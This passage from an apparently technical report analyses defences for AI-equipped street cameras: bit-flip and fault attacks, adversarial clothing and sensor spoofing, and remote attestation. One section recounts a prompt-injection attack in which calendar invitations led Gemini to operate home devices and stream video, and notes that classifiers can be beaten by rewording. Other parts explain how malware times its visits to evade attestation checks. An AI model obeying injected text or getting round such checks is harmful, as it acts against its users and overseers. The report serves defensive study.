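A fault can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to misbehave only when a pulse altered certain values inside it during inference (*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*). The network evaded several backdoor detectors, which usually search for triggers in the input. The attack needs both a dishonest supplier and someone next to the device with a pulse generator, so for 10,000 street cameras it is a much smaller worry than shared passwords.

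### Noticing damage and correcting it

Some defences only raise an alarm, while others can also restore the right output.

| Defence | Damage it can notice | When it restores the right output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two wrong bits in a word | When only one bit in the word is wrong | Extra memory, chosen at the design stage |
| Limits on each layer's output | None, as it clips values without an alarm | When clipping removes most of the error | Very little processing |
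| Checksums, hashes and keyed codes | Changes in the stored weights, at the next check | Never, without a clean copy of the weights | Processor time |
| Running each inference twice | Errors that affect only one run | When a further run is free of errors | Twice the processing |
| A smaller checking network | Errors that change the final answer | When the main network's weights are intact | More memory, and false alarms |

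Error-correcting memory adds a few bits to each word so that the hardware can locate a single wrong bit whenever it reads the word. A common layout adds eight bits to every 64, which comes to 512 KB for the crossing network. Huckelberry and colleagues describe microcontrollers that correct one wrong bit and detect two. If three or more bits are wrong, the word may look valid, or the hardware may change a bit that was right. Researchers have produced Rowhammer errors in error-correcting memory.

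*DeepNcode* (2024) notes that most recent work on quantised networks assumes single-bit flips spread over several weights, which is the easiest case for error correction. Neither the electromagnetic pulse experiment nor the laser experiment tested error correction. It would probably have failed against the pulse, because at the pulse's average error rate for eight-bit models, a 72-bit word would contain about five wrong bits. It should do better against a laser that alters one bit per word, since the check takes place during the read.

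Some defences limit a layer's outputs on the assumption that a damaged weight produces abnormally large values. One of them, Ranger, records the largest output of each layer on normal images and clips anything above it. Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger to their six smaller networks, and the CoarseHammer attack succeeded just as often as before. Eight-bit inference already clips outputs, and Ranger's limits matched the existing ones in 91% of the layers. A channel stuck at its maximum also stays within the limits. Much stricter limits on every channel cut the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed above 96% on the other five networks.

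They also tested DeepDyve, which runs a smaller checking network beside the main one and repeats the main inference when the two disagree. After 20 bit flips in each network, it flagged more than 96% of inputs, but the repeated inference used the same damaged weights and gave the same wrong answers. DeepDyve also flagged 9% of inputs when nothing was wrong, which on the crossing camera would mean about 78,000 unnecessary repeats a day.

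Repeating an inference works better against a brief laser or voltage fault than against a lasting memory error, because the second run reads the correct weights. The attacker then has to cause the same error twice. However, a processor that needs 90 of the 100 milliseconds between frames for one inference can't run the network twice per frame, so the maker has to plan for duplicate computation when choosing the chip.

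Checksums can detect changes in the weights without altering how the model computes its output. RADAR stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. *The Weight of a Bit* reports that RADAR detected 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18, with about 1% more computation and 5.6 KB of extra memory, which is about one checksum for every 500 weights. HASHTAG uses cryptographic hashes instead.

RADAR protects the top bits of eight-bit weights, and HASHTAG checks the layers that a bit search would choose. Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer avoids both by attacking biases. The argument is convincing, but they didn't test the attack against either defence. A hash over all the parameters would include the biases, so the criticism applies to what these two systems check rather than to checksums in general.

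An intruder who can write to memory could replace an ordinary checksum along with the weight. A keyed code, such as a message authentication code, prevents this if the key is kept in the trusted execution environment. The key adds little protection against Rowhammer or a laser if the reference hashes are stored where the attacker can't alter them. The maker can put those hashes in the signed list that comes with the model.

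### Proving that no flip matters

A maker could try to prove in advance that a network tolerates memory errors, instead of watching for them. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes a network, a range of inputs and a limit on the number of flipped bits. The tool first treats each vulnerable parameter as a range of possible values and calculates a range of outputs that may be too wide but includes every possible one. If the network's answer is the same throughout that range, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool turns the question into an exact optimisation problem, which takes longer but can settle it.

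The tests covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of four to eight bits, under attacks that flip one to four bits. By default, the attacker can alter only one parameter. The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits and avoiding aircraft collisions. The tool proved most of the networks in the benchmark safe for the inputs tested.

The crossing network is much harder to verify. Its 32 million weight bits allow about 500 trillion pairs of flips. The tool avoids testing each pair, but it has been tested only on far smaller networks. A proof also covers only the chosen inputs, such as small variations of one image, and the network will keep receiving new images from the street. The biggest gap is that the method gives biases the same number of bits as weights, so a network could pass and still be vulnerable to an attack on 32-bit biases. Verification may be better suited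 to a tiny network in a pump sensor, if its biases are eight bits wide.

### A checking budget for the camera

Regular hashing is realistic for the crossing camera. Suppose the processor can hash 20 MB a second and the maker allows 1% of its time for the job. Hashing 4 MB of weights takes 0.2 seconds at full speed, so at 1% a complete pass takes 20 seconds. A bit flip at a random moment goes unnoticed for 10 seconds on average, or 100 inferences. An attacker who knows the order of the checks could flip a bit just after it is checked, and the change would go unnoticed for the full 20 seconds.

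The camera could divide the model into 200 blocks of 20 KB and check one block after each frame, which takes a millisecond. The reference hashes take up 6.4 KB. The program has to check the copy that the accelerator uses, because that copy can contain errors even when another copy in memory is intact.

Ten seconds is most of the time a slow walker needs to cross a 12-metre road. Using 5% of the processor cuts the sweep to four seconds and the average delay to two seconds, or 20 inferences. The extra processor time seems worthwhile if the city relies on the camera to protect slow walkers. If the crossing's fixed timing is already long enough for them, 1% is sufficient.

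When a check fails, the camera should stop sending requests to the traffic light, so the crossing returns to fixed timing. The camera can then reload the damaged block from flash, check it against the signed hash, and run its stored test images before resuming. If the errors come back, the cause may be a failing chip or an attacker who is still present. The camera should then stay disconnected from the light until someone has inspected the camera.

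### Guarding the biases first

The CoarseHammer measurements suggest that guarding only the high-precision tensors would greatly reduce the amount of data to protect, though the paper doesn't test this and the estimates here are inferences. In the six smaller networks, these tensors made up between 0.2% and 9.7% of the parameter bits. The highest share was in a network with only 22,600 parameters. At these percentages, the 4 MB crossing network would have between 8 KB and about 390 KB of high-precision tensors.

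If the fragile tensors take up about 8 KB, the camera could check every bias before every inference. Hashing 8 KB takes 0.4 milliseconds, so ten checks a second use 0.4% of the processor. A total budget of 1% would leave 0.6% for the eight-bit weights, enough to check them all every 33 seconds. The camera would then catch damage to a bias before it could affect the light, unless the damage occurred in the brief interval between the check and the inference. If the fragile tensors take up 390 KB, checking them before every inference would use almost a fifth of the processor, so a check every two seconds would be more reasonable.

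With three copies of the biases, the camera could correct an error immediately by taking a majority vote on each bit. This needs only 16 KB of extra memory for 8 KB of biases. The copies should be far apart, since the electromagnetic pulse corrupted memory in a regular pattern and might damage neighbouring copies in the same way. Moving the biases into memory inside the processor would also protect them from Rowhammer, but not from a laser.

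The eight-bit weights still need the slower sweep, because an attacker who searches for damaging bits to flip can ruin a network without changing any biases. But it makes sense to start with the biases, because they take the least work to check and an attacker can damage them without knowing any of the weights. A maker can measure the biases' share of its own model in a few minutes, and should do so before dividing the budget for checks.

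## Defending sensors and inputs against deception

A crossing camera can pass every check described so far and still miss a pedestrian because of what the pedestrian is wearing. Its firmware, model file and weights in memory are all genuine. The attacker has changed only what reaches the sensor, which requires no password, software flaw or access to the device.

### What counts as an adversarial input

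For a model f and an input x, an adversarial input is x + δ, where the attacker chooses the change δ so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the change's size, and ε is the limit on it. A common measure is the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 4/255, the attacker can shift each value by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image, a change people rarely notice.

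Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because the attacker can push every pixel in the harmful direction. Suppose part of a network adds up 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel changes by 4/255 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.016. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by 1.57, a hundred times as much. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, credit Goodfellow and others with linking neural networks' fragility to this roughly linear behaviour. They add that researchers were fooling spam filters with small edits in the mid-2000s, long before anyone tried it on deep networks.

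In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to calculate which changes to an input would mislead it. An attacker without the weights can try a black-box transfer attack, which means preparing the input on a similar public network and hoping it also works on the target.

### Pixels, patterns, signals and words

Digital attacks change the sensor's data after it is captured. They fit the formal definition best because the attacker controls every pixel. But the attacker needs access to the data between the sensor and the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a threat model in which someone intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Anyone with that much access to a crossing camera has easier ways to disable it, so digital attacks are probably more useful to the maker for testing than to a criminal.

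A printed pattern covers only part of the scene, but the attacker can change the pixels in that part by any amount, rather than by a few steps each. The pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed patches worn by volunteers in front of person detectors, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The paper reports high success rates, but 20 trials are too few to measure them precisely. Even if all 20 succeed, the true rate could be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level.

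Attackers can deceive a sensor directly by feeding it false signals. Radar measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves, and LiDAR measures distance from reflected laser pulses, so an attacker can fake the reflection of an object that isn't there. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, which works out an unknown radar's settings in real time and can then add, remove or move objects in the radar's readings. Another system, mmSpoof, deceived commercial car radars from more than 100 metres away. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes passive tags that distort radar echoes without a transmitter. They falsified an object's angle, speed or distance in over 90% of attempts.

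A device that contains a language model can also receive instructions hidden in the text or speech it processes. The formal definition is little help here because the attacker can use ordinary sentences of any length.

### Stop signs that real cars still recognised

Academic studies usually measure an attack's success rate by running a network on individual images. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks also work on commercially sold cars. They took three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a recogniser, and prepared each on two public networks. They drove four recent car models from best-selling US brands towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others recognised only one each, which made 30 combinations of attack, network,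 car and sign.

Two combinations worked in all three attempts, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. They still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, whereas a fake sign has to be stored only once. If an attack succeeds with probability f at each of m moments, hiding succeeds with probability f^m and faking with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. For f = 0.5 and m = 5, that is 3% for hiding and 97% for faking. The value of m is roughly the distance at which the car first detects the sign, divided by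 how far the car travels in the time it needs to store one.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated the three hiding attacks this way, average success rates fell from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%, even for an attacker who knew the network. But memory can't explain all of the cars' resistance, because both successful combinations were against a car with a memory for signs, and the one car without it withstood all six attacks on it. The manufacturers don't publish their software, so the researchers could only suggest other causes.

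The study is good evidence that published stickers rarely transfer to commercial cars, but weaker evidence that those cars are safe. The tests took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and the researchers didn't test the cars with fake signs, which their formula suggests would work better. An attacker could also buy one of these cars and practise on it.

### Orders in a calendar invitation

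A language model receives its owner's requests and other people's text through the same input, and can confuse the two. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to demonstrate this on Google's Gemini assistants. They placed instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked about the day's meetings, the assistant read the invitation and later acted on the text as if the user had written it. The 14 attacks included switching on a boiler, opening windows and streaming video of the user, and the researchers rated ten of them high risk or worse.

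The boiler and the windows received valid commands from an authorised account. The authentication and authorisation checks that would have protected DJI's vacuums do not stop this kind of attack, because the assistant has permission to open the windows.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google then began requiring user confirmation for sensitive actions, including device control, added classifiers to detect injected instructions, and tightened its handling of links. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes, but this test was internal, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust.

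Nassi and colleagues also recommend separating instructions from data more strictly. For example, the assistant could refuse to start another tool after reading outside text unless the user confirms it. Most of these rules need very little computation, but a check that compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside text roughly doubles the inference work. The researchers estimate that a combination of such measures would reduce every risk to medium or below, but they based this estimate on rescoring the attacks and did not test the defences.

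An attacker who knows about a classifier can reword the instructions until they pass, and one who knows the user must confirm actions can make the request look routine and hope the user taps "yes" without reading it. A fixed rule outside the model is harder to get around. For example, a household robot's motor controller could accept movement commands only from the owner's app, even if a note on the fridge leads the language model to issue its own. This makes the robot less useful, because it can no longer act on a note its owner left there. The crossing camera doesn't have this problem because its network can't read, which is a good reason not to replace that network with a more general model.

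### Training on attacks

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct answer for x and L measures the error. In practice, the maker searches for a harmful change to each training image, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the changed image right. If each search takes ten steps, training costs roughly eleven times as much as usual. The device itself does no extra work, but most of the evidence comes from larger computers, as the gap in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues suggests.

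An attacker who knows about the training can use a change larger than ε. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a person detector whose training covered changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. In simulated images, the detector scored 93.72 on people in randomly patterned clothes but 5.97 when the clothes carried a pattern designed to fool it. A detector without this training scored 0.03 on adversarial clothes, so the training helped, but too little to be useful against this attack.

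The team then printed one shirt and one pair of trousers with a pattern designed to beat nine defences at once. In photographs of two people turning around in these clothes, the undefended detector missed the wearer 96.06% of the time, and each of the nine defended detectors did so more than 64% of the time.

Patch size explains some of this. One of the nine defences limits unusually large values inside the network, much as Ranger does for damaged weights. It worked fairly well against patches with sides one-fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person. When the researchers made the patch 50% wider and designed it with the defence in mind, the defence no longer helped. Vendors who quote a defence's success rate should therefore state the patch size and whether the attacker knew about the defence.

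### A guarantee that costs too much

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical proof. The device makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that, for a yes-or-no question, no change smaller than R can alter that answer, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.933 becomes 1.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

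The device can't measure p exactly, so it uses a deliberately low estimate. If all n runs agree, and the device allows a one in 1,000 chance that the estimate is too high, the estimate is 0.001^(1/n). The table assumes that the crossing camera's processor can run only ten inferences a second.

| Runs per image | Estimate of p if all agree | Guaranteed R | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 1 second |
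| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.5σ | 100 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ | 2.8 hours |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs in their main experiments. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, that many runs can guarantee a radius R of at most 0.95, measured as L2 distance. Changing one pixel from black to white is a change of 1, and a shirt pattern that alters 2,500 pixels by 0.3 each is a change of 15. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can therefore exceed R with a printed pattern. More noise increases R, but it also makes real pedestrians harder to detect.

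Smoothing is therefore a poor choice for the crossing. It might suit a factory sensor that classifies one vibration recording an hour, because that device has time for 1,000 runs and its attacker may be limited to small changes.

### Three frames and a radar

Checks across time and between sensors are much cheaper. Suppose the city adds a radar to the camera's pole, since relying on reports from other devices brings its own risks. The camera now requests more time only if it detects a person in three successive frames and the radar detects one during the third. In this invented example, each sensor reports a person in 1% of frames when nobody is there and misses a person in 5% of frames when someone is.

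If errors are independent, the probability that four frames in a row produce a false request is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. At 10 frames per second, each camera would make a false request about once every 116 days, compared with 8,640 times a day if one frame were enough. The probability of detecting a real person in all four frames is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the miss rate rises from 5% to 18.5%. This matters little if the person stays in view, because one second contains two separate sets of four frames, and the chance that both fail is about 3.4%.

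| Rule for requesting time | False request | Missed person | To hide a person, fool | To fake a person, fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, one frame | 1% | 5% | The camera | The camera, once |
| Camera, three frames in a row | 0.0001% | 14.3% | The camera, in one frame of every three | The camera, three times in a row |
| Camera, three frames in a row, and radar | 0.000001% | 18.5% | Either sensor | Both sensors |
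| Either sensor, three frames in a row | 0.0002% | 2.0% | Both sensors | Either sensor |

Errors caused by an attacker are not independent. A life-size poster of a person that fools the camera in one frame will also fool it in the next two. The probability of a false request is then 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01, or 1%, which is a million times the figure for independent errors. If the attacker also spoofs the radar, a false request is almost certain. Accidental errors can be linked too. For example, a low sun may dazzle the camera for several minutes.

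Hiding is even easier, because the rule requires detections in three consecutive frames. Suppose adversarial clothes reduce the camera's detection rate to 4% per frame, and the wearer takes ten seconds to cross. If errors were independent between frames, a camera that requires only one detection would have a 98% chance of detecting the wearer during the crossing, while one that requires three in a row would have less than a 1% chance. The 98% is too optimistic, since the wearer shows the camera the same side for most of the crossing and misses in nearby frames are therefore related, but the one-frame rule would still detect the wearer more often.

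Tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, can help both defenders and attackers. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that hiding from a detector in one frame achieves little if the system finds the person again later. But tracking can also retain a false object through frames in which the attack fails. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that placing a false LiDAR object within 5 metres of a car is difficult with current methods. A more distant one that moves convincingly may still make the car brake, because the car predicts a collision.

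Several experiments have fooled two kinds of sensor at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes 3D-printed objects that both sensors failed to detect, with a success rate above 90%. *Navigating Threats* (2024) covers a single passive object designed to deceive camera, LiDAR and radar, which is closer to the crossing's case. The evidence for coordinated false signals is weaker. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), researchers fed the software the results they expected from a laser attack on a camera and a LiDAR, and left building the equipment to future work. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, also tested their combined attack only in simulation, and found that few of the 48 studies they reviewed had attacked combined sensors.

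A false request at the crossing delays drivers by a few seconds, up to the limit set in the traffic controller, while a missed pedestrian could be hit by a car. The city should therefore choose the last rule in the table and let either sensor request more time. A delivery van on a motorway might need the opposite rule, because braking hard for a person who isn't there can also kill someone.

Comparing the two sensors' finished detections takes almost no processing, so the main costs are buying the radar, powering it and aligning it with the camera. Combining their raw data could catch subtler contradictions, but Khan and colleagues note that this needs considerable computing power and precise calibration. Whichever rule the city chooses, the camera should report long disagreements between the sensors, since they suggest that one is faulty or being deceived. An attacker who fools both sensors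 in the same way causes no disagreement, and the slow walker then depends on the crossing's fixed timing.

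## Proving to an outside checker that a device is intact

Secure boot stops a camera from starting altered software, but it gives the city's server no evidence of what the camera is running. The server can request a report from the camera, but an intruder who controls all the camera's software can falsify it.

A server can't tell from the content of a camera's answer whether the camera has been hijacked, because a hijacked camera can compute anything an intact one can. If the server asks for a hash of the firmware, malware can send a stored copy of the original 32-byte hash. If the server asks for a hash of the firmware combined with a new random number, the malware can compute it from a saved copy of the original firmware. Requiring a signature doesn't help if the key is in ordinary memory, because the malware can use the key too.

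A root of trust is a part of the device that an intruder can't alter, so a server can use it to check the rest. In a camera, for example, the chip holds a key that only one small, unchangeable program can read. That program computes a hash of the rest of memory and authenticates it with the key. Malware can still block the program or discard its reply, but it can't forge a reply, so the server should count the check as failed if none arrives in time.

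### Challenge, measurement, reply and comparison

Remote attestation is a protocol by which a device proves to an outside party, the verifier, which software it holds. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, present a system called VRASED that does this on very simple chips. Applied to camera 17, a check would have four steps:

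1. The verifier sends a challenge c, a number it has never used before.
2. The protected program on the camera reads the memory M and computes H = HMAC(KDF(K, c), M). K is the camera's secret key, KDF is a formula that derives a one-time key from K and c, and HMAC is a common message authentication code.
3. The camera sends H to the verifier.
4. The verifier has K and a copy of the genuine software, so it does the same calculation and compares the results.

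If the verifier reused a challenge, malware could replay a reply recorded before the break-in. If malware could read the key K, it could compute the right reply from a copy of the genuine firmware. Without a reference copy, the verifier would have nothing to compare the 32-byte reply with.

The operator has to update the reference with every release, and during a staged update two versions are valid at once. Each camera also has its own local settings, so a single hash over everything would require a separate reference for each of the 10,000 cameras. Measuring the firmware, the model file and the local settings separately is easier, since all the cameras share the first two. The city should ask which memory a vendor's product measures, because a check of only program code would pass a camera with a replaced model, and a check of only flash memory would miss a flipped bit in working memory.

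The verifier holds every camera's secret key, so an attacker who breaks into the verifier can forge reports from the whole fleet. Signatures avoid this, but they take longer to compute on a small chip.

Nothing may interrupt the measurement or change the memory while it runs. Otherwise, malware could copy itself from memory the program hasn't measured yet to memory it has already measured. Malware can also hide in unused memory. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) notes that some protocols fill this memory with random values before measuring.

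Attackers can also misuse the checks to keep a device busy. VRASED takes 0.45 seconds to measure 4 KB on an 8 MHz chip, so two forged requests a second would take up 90% of the processor's time. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes a remedy in which the verifier adds a code computed from the challenge and the shared key, and the device accepts only challenges larger than the last one it accepted. The device can then reject forged and replayed requests before it starts the slow measurement.

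### Who supplies the evidence and who acts on it

The IETF's RFC 9334, published in 2023, defines common terms for remote attestation procedures, or RATS. The camera is the attester and produces evidence. The verifier evaluates the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party acts on that result. At the crossing, the relying party could be the traffic controller, which needs only the result that camera 17 passed at 14:05, not a list of firmware hashes.

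The reference value provider, usually the camera maker, supplies the expected measurements. An endorser, often the chip maker, vouches for the hardware that protects the key. The owners of the verifier and the relying party decide what counts as a pass and what happens after a failure.

One company can hold several of these roles. If the camera maker supplies the reference values and also runs the verifier, the city is relying on the maker's own judgment that its cameras are intact. The city would do better to run the verifier itself, or hire an independent party to run it, and to get the reference values with every release.

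### Stopwatches and protected keys

For older devices that have no protected key, SWATT measures how long the device takes to answer. According to *Swarm-Net* (Kohli, Kohli and colleagues, 2024), the device performs more than 50,000 hash steps over its memory in an unpredictable order. Malware has to intercept the reads that would reveal it, which delays the answer. If this took three extra clock cycles per step on an 8 MHz chip, the delay would be about 19 milliseconds.

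SWATT doesn't suit street cameras. A technician with a laptop and a cable could measure that delay, but over the internet, ordinary network delays can vary by as much. A faster computer elsewhere could also calculate the answer for the hijacked device. Kohli and colleagues add that the check takes minutes, during which the device can do little else.

Kohli and colleagues propose Swarm-Net, a software check that doesn't depend on timing. A neural network examines the working memory of several connected devices for unusual contents. In tests on groups of four and six devices, it accepted 99.96% of readings from authentic firmware and detected all the altered firmware. At that rate, one round of checks on 10,000 cameras would produce about four false alarms. A bigger problem is that ordinary software on each device sends the readings, so malware could falsify them. The researchers tested replayed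 and randomly altered readings, but malware that calculates what genuine memory would contain would be harder to detect.

Hardware-based systems keep the key and the measurement in dedicated circuits. One example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip common in PCs. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) notes that the cheapest TPM costs about ten times as much as the MSP430, the microcontroller used in the paper. That makes a TPM too expensive for a cheap pump sensor. The crossing camera may already have a trusted execution environment that can serve the same purpose.

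VRASED combines software and hardware. Its measuring program runs from read-only memory, while a small circuit monitors the processor and resets the chip if other software accesses the key or anything interrupts the measurement. VRASED needs 6.3% more logic cells than the unmodified processor, 4.5 KB of read-only memory and 2.3 KB of reserved working memory. SANCUS, which does everything in hardware, was almost three times as fast but added 12 times as many look-up tables (small blocks of logic) and 22 times as many registers.

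VRASED's designers also verified it formally, using software to check mathematical proofs that the design obeys a set of written rules. This work exposed a mistake in SMART, an earlier hybrid, which assumed that a processor turns off interrupts instantly. The real delay gave malware a brief chance to steal the key. VRASED's proofs assume that the processor follows its specification, the compiler translates the code faithfully and the attacker never touches the hardware. They don't cover attacks that use lasers or voltage faults like those that broke the RP2350.

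Speed limits what such a small chip can check. At 0.45 seconds per 4 KB, measuring the 4 MB crossing network would take seven and a half minutes. The camera's larger processor would need only 0.2 seconds at the hashing speed assumed earlier. VRASED also requires a modified processor, so a camera maker can't add it with a software update. The researchers built theirs on a programmable test chip.

### Proving that a program ran

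A camera can hold genuine software and still send false results. Attestation shows that the software was in memory, but not that it ran or produced the output the server received. A proof of execution is evidence that a given program ran to completion on a given device and produced a given output.

SMART was meant to prove that a device had run a program by measuring the program and then starting it, but malware could interrupt the program before it finished. APEX, described in a 2019 paper by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, runs the program first and measures afterwards. It adds a one-bit flag that software cannot write. The hardware sets the flag to 1 only if the program ran from start to finish without interruption and nothing else changed its data. Any later change to the program or its output clears the flag. VRASED then measures the program, the output and the flag together. The extra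 hardware adds about 2% more registers and 12% more look-up tables.

*Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that APEX doesn't protect against attacks that make genuine instructions run in the wrong order. For example, an oversized message might overwrite an address in memory, making the program jump past a safety check. Control-flow attestation detects this by recording the destination of every jump, so the verifier can check the route the program took.

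These records can be very large. If the crossing network's code ran a loop once per weight and each pass added four bytes, one inference would produce a 16 MB log, four times the size of the model. Early systems sent only a hash of the log. *SpecCFA* (Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) explains that the verifier then has to work out which route through the program could have produced that hash. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has about a trillion possible routes.

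In SpecCFA, the verifier lists the sequences of jumps it expects most often, and the device replaces each one in its log with a short symbol. In several cases this made the logs at least ten times smaller without losing information. The method should suit neural networks well, because most of their arithmetic follows the same sequence of jumps for every image. A hijacked device could still withhold a log that reveals the attack, so newer designs have the root of trust send the log.

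Some attacks corrupt a program's data without changing the path it takes through its code. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) describes DIALED, which also records the program's inputs so that the verifier can rerun the program and compare the results. A crossing camera's inputs include every image, so the camera would have to send its street footage to the verifier.

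| Method | What a pass shows | What must be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing (SWATT) | Expected software was in memory during the check | Timing is precise and no faster computer helps | Minutes of processing |
| Dedicated hardware (TPM, SANCUS) | Expected software was in memory during the check | Nobody has broken the hardware | A separate chip or much more circuitry |
| Verified hybrid (VRASED) | Expected software was in memory during the check | Nobody has broken the hardware | 6.3% more logic and 0.45 seconds per 4 KB |
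| Proof of execution (APEX) | The program ran to the end and produced this output | The program has no flaw that lets an attacker redirect it | More hardware and no interruptions during the run |
| Control-flow attestation (Tiny-CFA) | The program took a permitted route | The verifier knows the permitted routes | Large logs |
| Data-flow attestation (DIALED) | The output follows from the recorded inputs | The verifier can rerun the program | Larger logs and less privacy |

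### VECODI and the cost of a signature

VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues published in June 2026, applies proof of execution to neural networks running on an off-the-shelf microcontroller. In its scheme, a model provider supplies the network, the device runs it, a model consumer requests results, and a verifier checks them. For the crossing, the maker would be the provider, and the city's server could be both consumer and verifier.

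The provider first installs the model, the keys and a program that reads the sensor and runs the network. It then signs a permission that names the consumer and limits the number of inferences. For each inference, the consumer signs a numbered request. Code in the TEE checks the request, turns off interrupts and runs the program in a protected part of ordinary memory. When the program finishes, the TEE code wipes the program's temporary data, closes the protected area and signs a proof with the device's private key.

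The proof covers the program, the model's identity, the request number, any public settings in the request, the output and the provider's public key. The verifier can therefore reject a result that came from another device, a different model, an altered program or an unfinished run. The program reads the sensor itself and the proof covers that program, so the verifier doesn't need the image and the footage can stay on the camera.

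Kiri and colleagues built a prototype on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board, which has a 110 MHz Arm processor. Keeping the inference program out of the TEE made the trusted computing base 95.64% smaller. VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to an inference of about 1.16 seconds. That figure leaves out the 230 milliseconds needed to sign the proof, which is fair in a comparison because the other system would have to sign its output too. But a buyer's device would also have to sign each proof, so a result with a proof takes almost 1.4 seconds on this board.

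At that signing speed, the crossing camera couldn't sign a proof for every frame, since ten signatures would take 2.3 seconds. Kiri and colleagues suggest covering several inferences with one proof. The city could also request one proof in each 90-second signal cycle, or 960 a day, which would take less than four minutes in total to sign. The server should request the proof even when the camera reports nobody, because an attacker who controls the camera can hide a pedestrian by keeping it from requesting more time.

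Malware could also delay a request until the pedestrian has left, then run the genuine network on an empty crossing. The numbered request doesn't prevent this, so the verifier needs to set a deadline for the reply. On the prototype, a two-second limit would leave about 0.6 seconds for network delays or stalling.

The security evidence consists of written arguments and one test for each type of attack. The researchers tried to read the hidden weights, alter protected code, replay a request, exceed the inference limit and substitute a different model identity, and the board blocked every attempt. This evidence is weaker than VRASED's machine-checked proofs. Another drawback is that turning off interrupts keeps the board from responding to anything else for more than a second, which may be too long for a robot that has to stop its motors.

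VECODI's claims also don't cover physical attacks such as fault injection, and someone who extracts a camera's signing key can forge that camera's proofs.

### Ten minutes between checks

An ordinary attestation result describes memory only at the moment of the check. Suppose the server checks each camera every hour, and malware arrives at a random moment, stays for ten minutes and erases itself. In those ten minutes it can falsify 6,000 inferences, at ten per second. The chance that a check catches it is 10/60, or one in six. Over four such visits, the chance of catching it at least once is only 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%.

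An attacker who knows when checks are scheduled can avoid detection by infecting the device just after one check and removing the malware before the next. Random timing helps only if the malware gets no warning. A request from the server is a warning, because malware that controls the network connection can delay the request and erase itself before the measurement starts.

The root of trust should therefore start the measurements itself. In self-measurement, the device measures its memory on its own schedule and stores the results for the verifier to collect later, so measurements can continue during a network outage. Ahmadi and colleagues describe two systems, ERASMUS and SeED, that can choose the measurement times using a random number generator and a secret seed, both in protected hardware. If the verifier also has the seed, it can calculate when each record should exist, so deleting a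 record that shows tampering leaves a gap the verifier can detect.

If the device relies on a clock, the clock needs protection too. Otherwise malware could set it forward while the software is still genuine, collect passing results with future dates, and present them to the checker during the attack.

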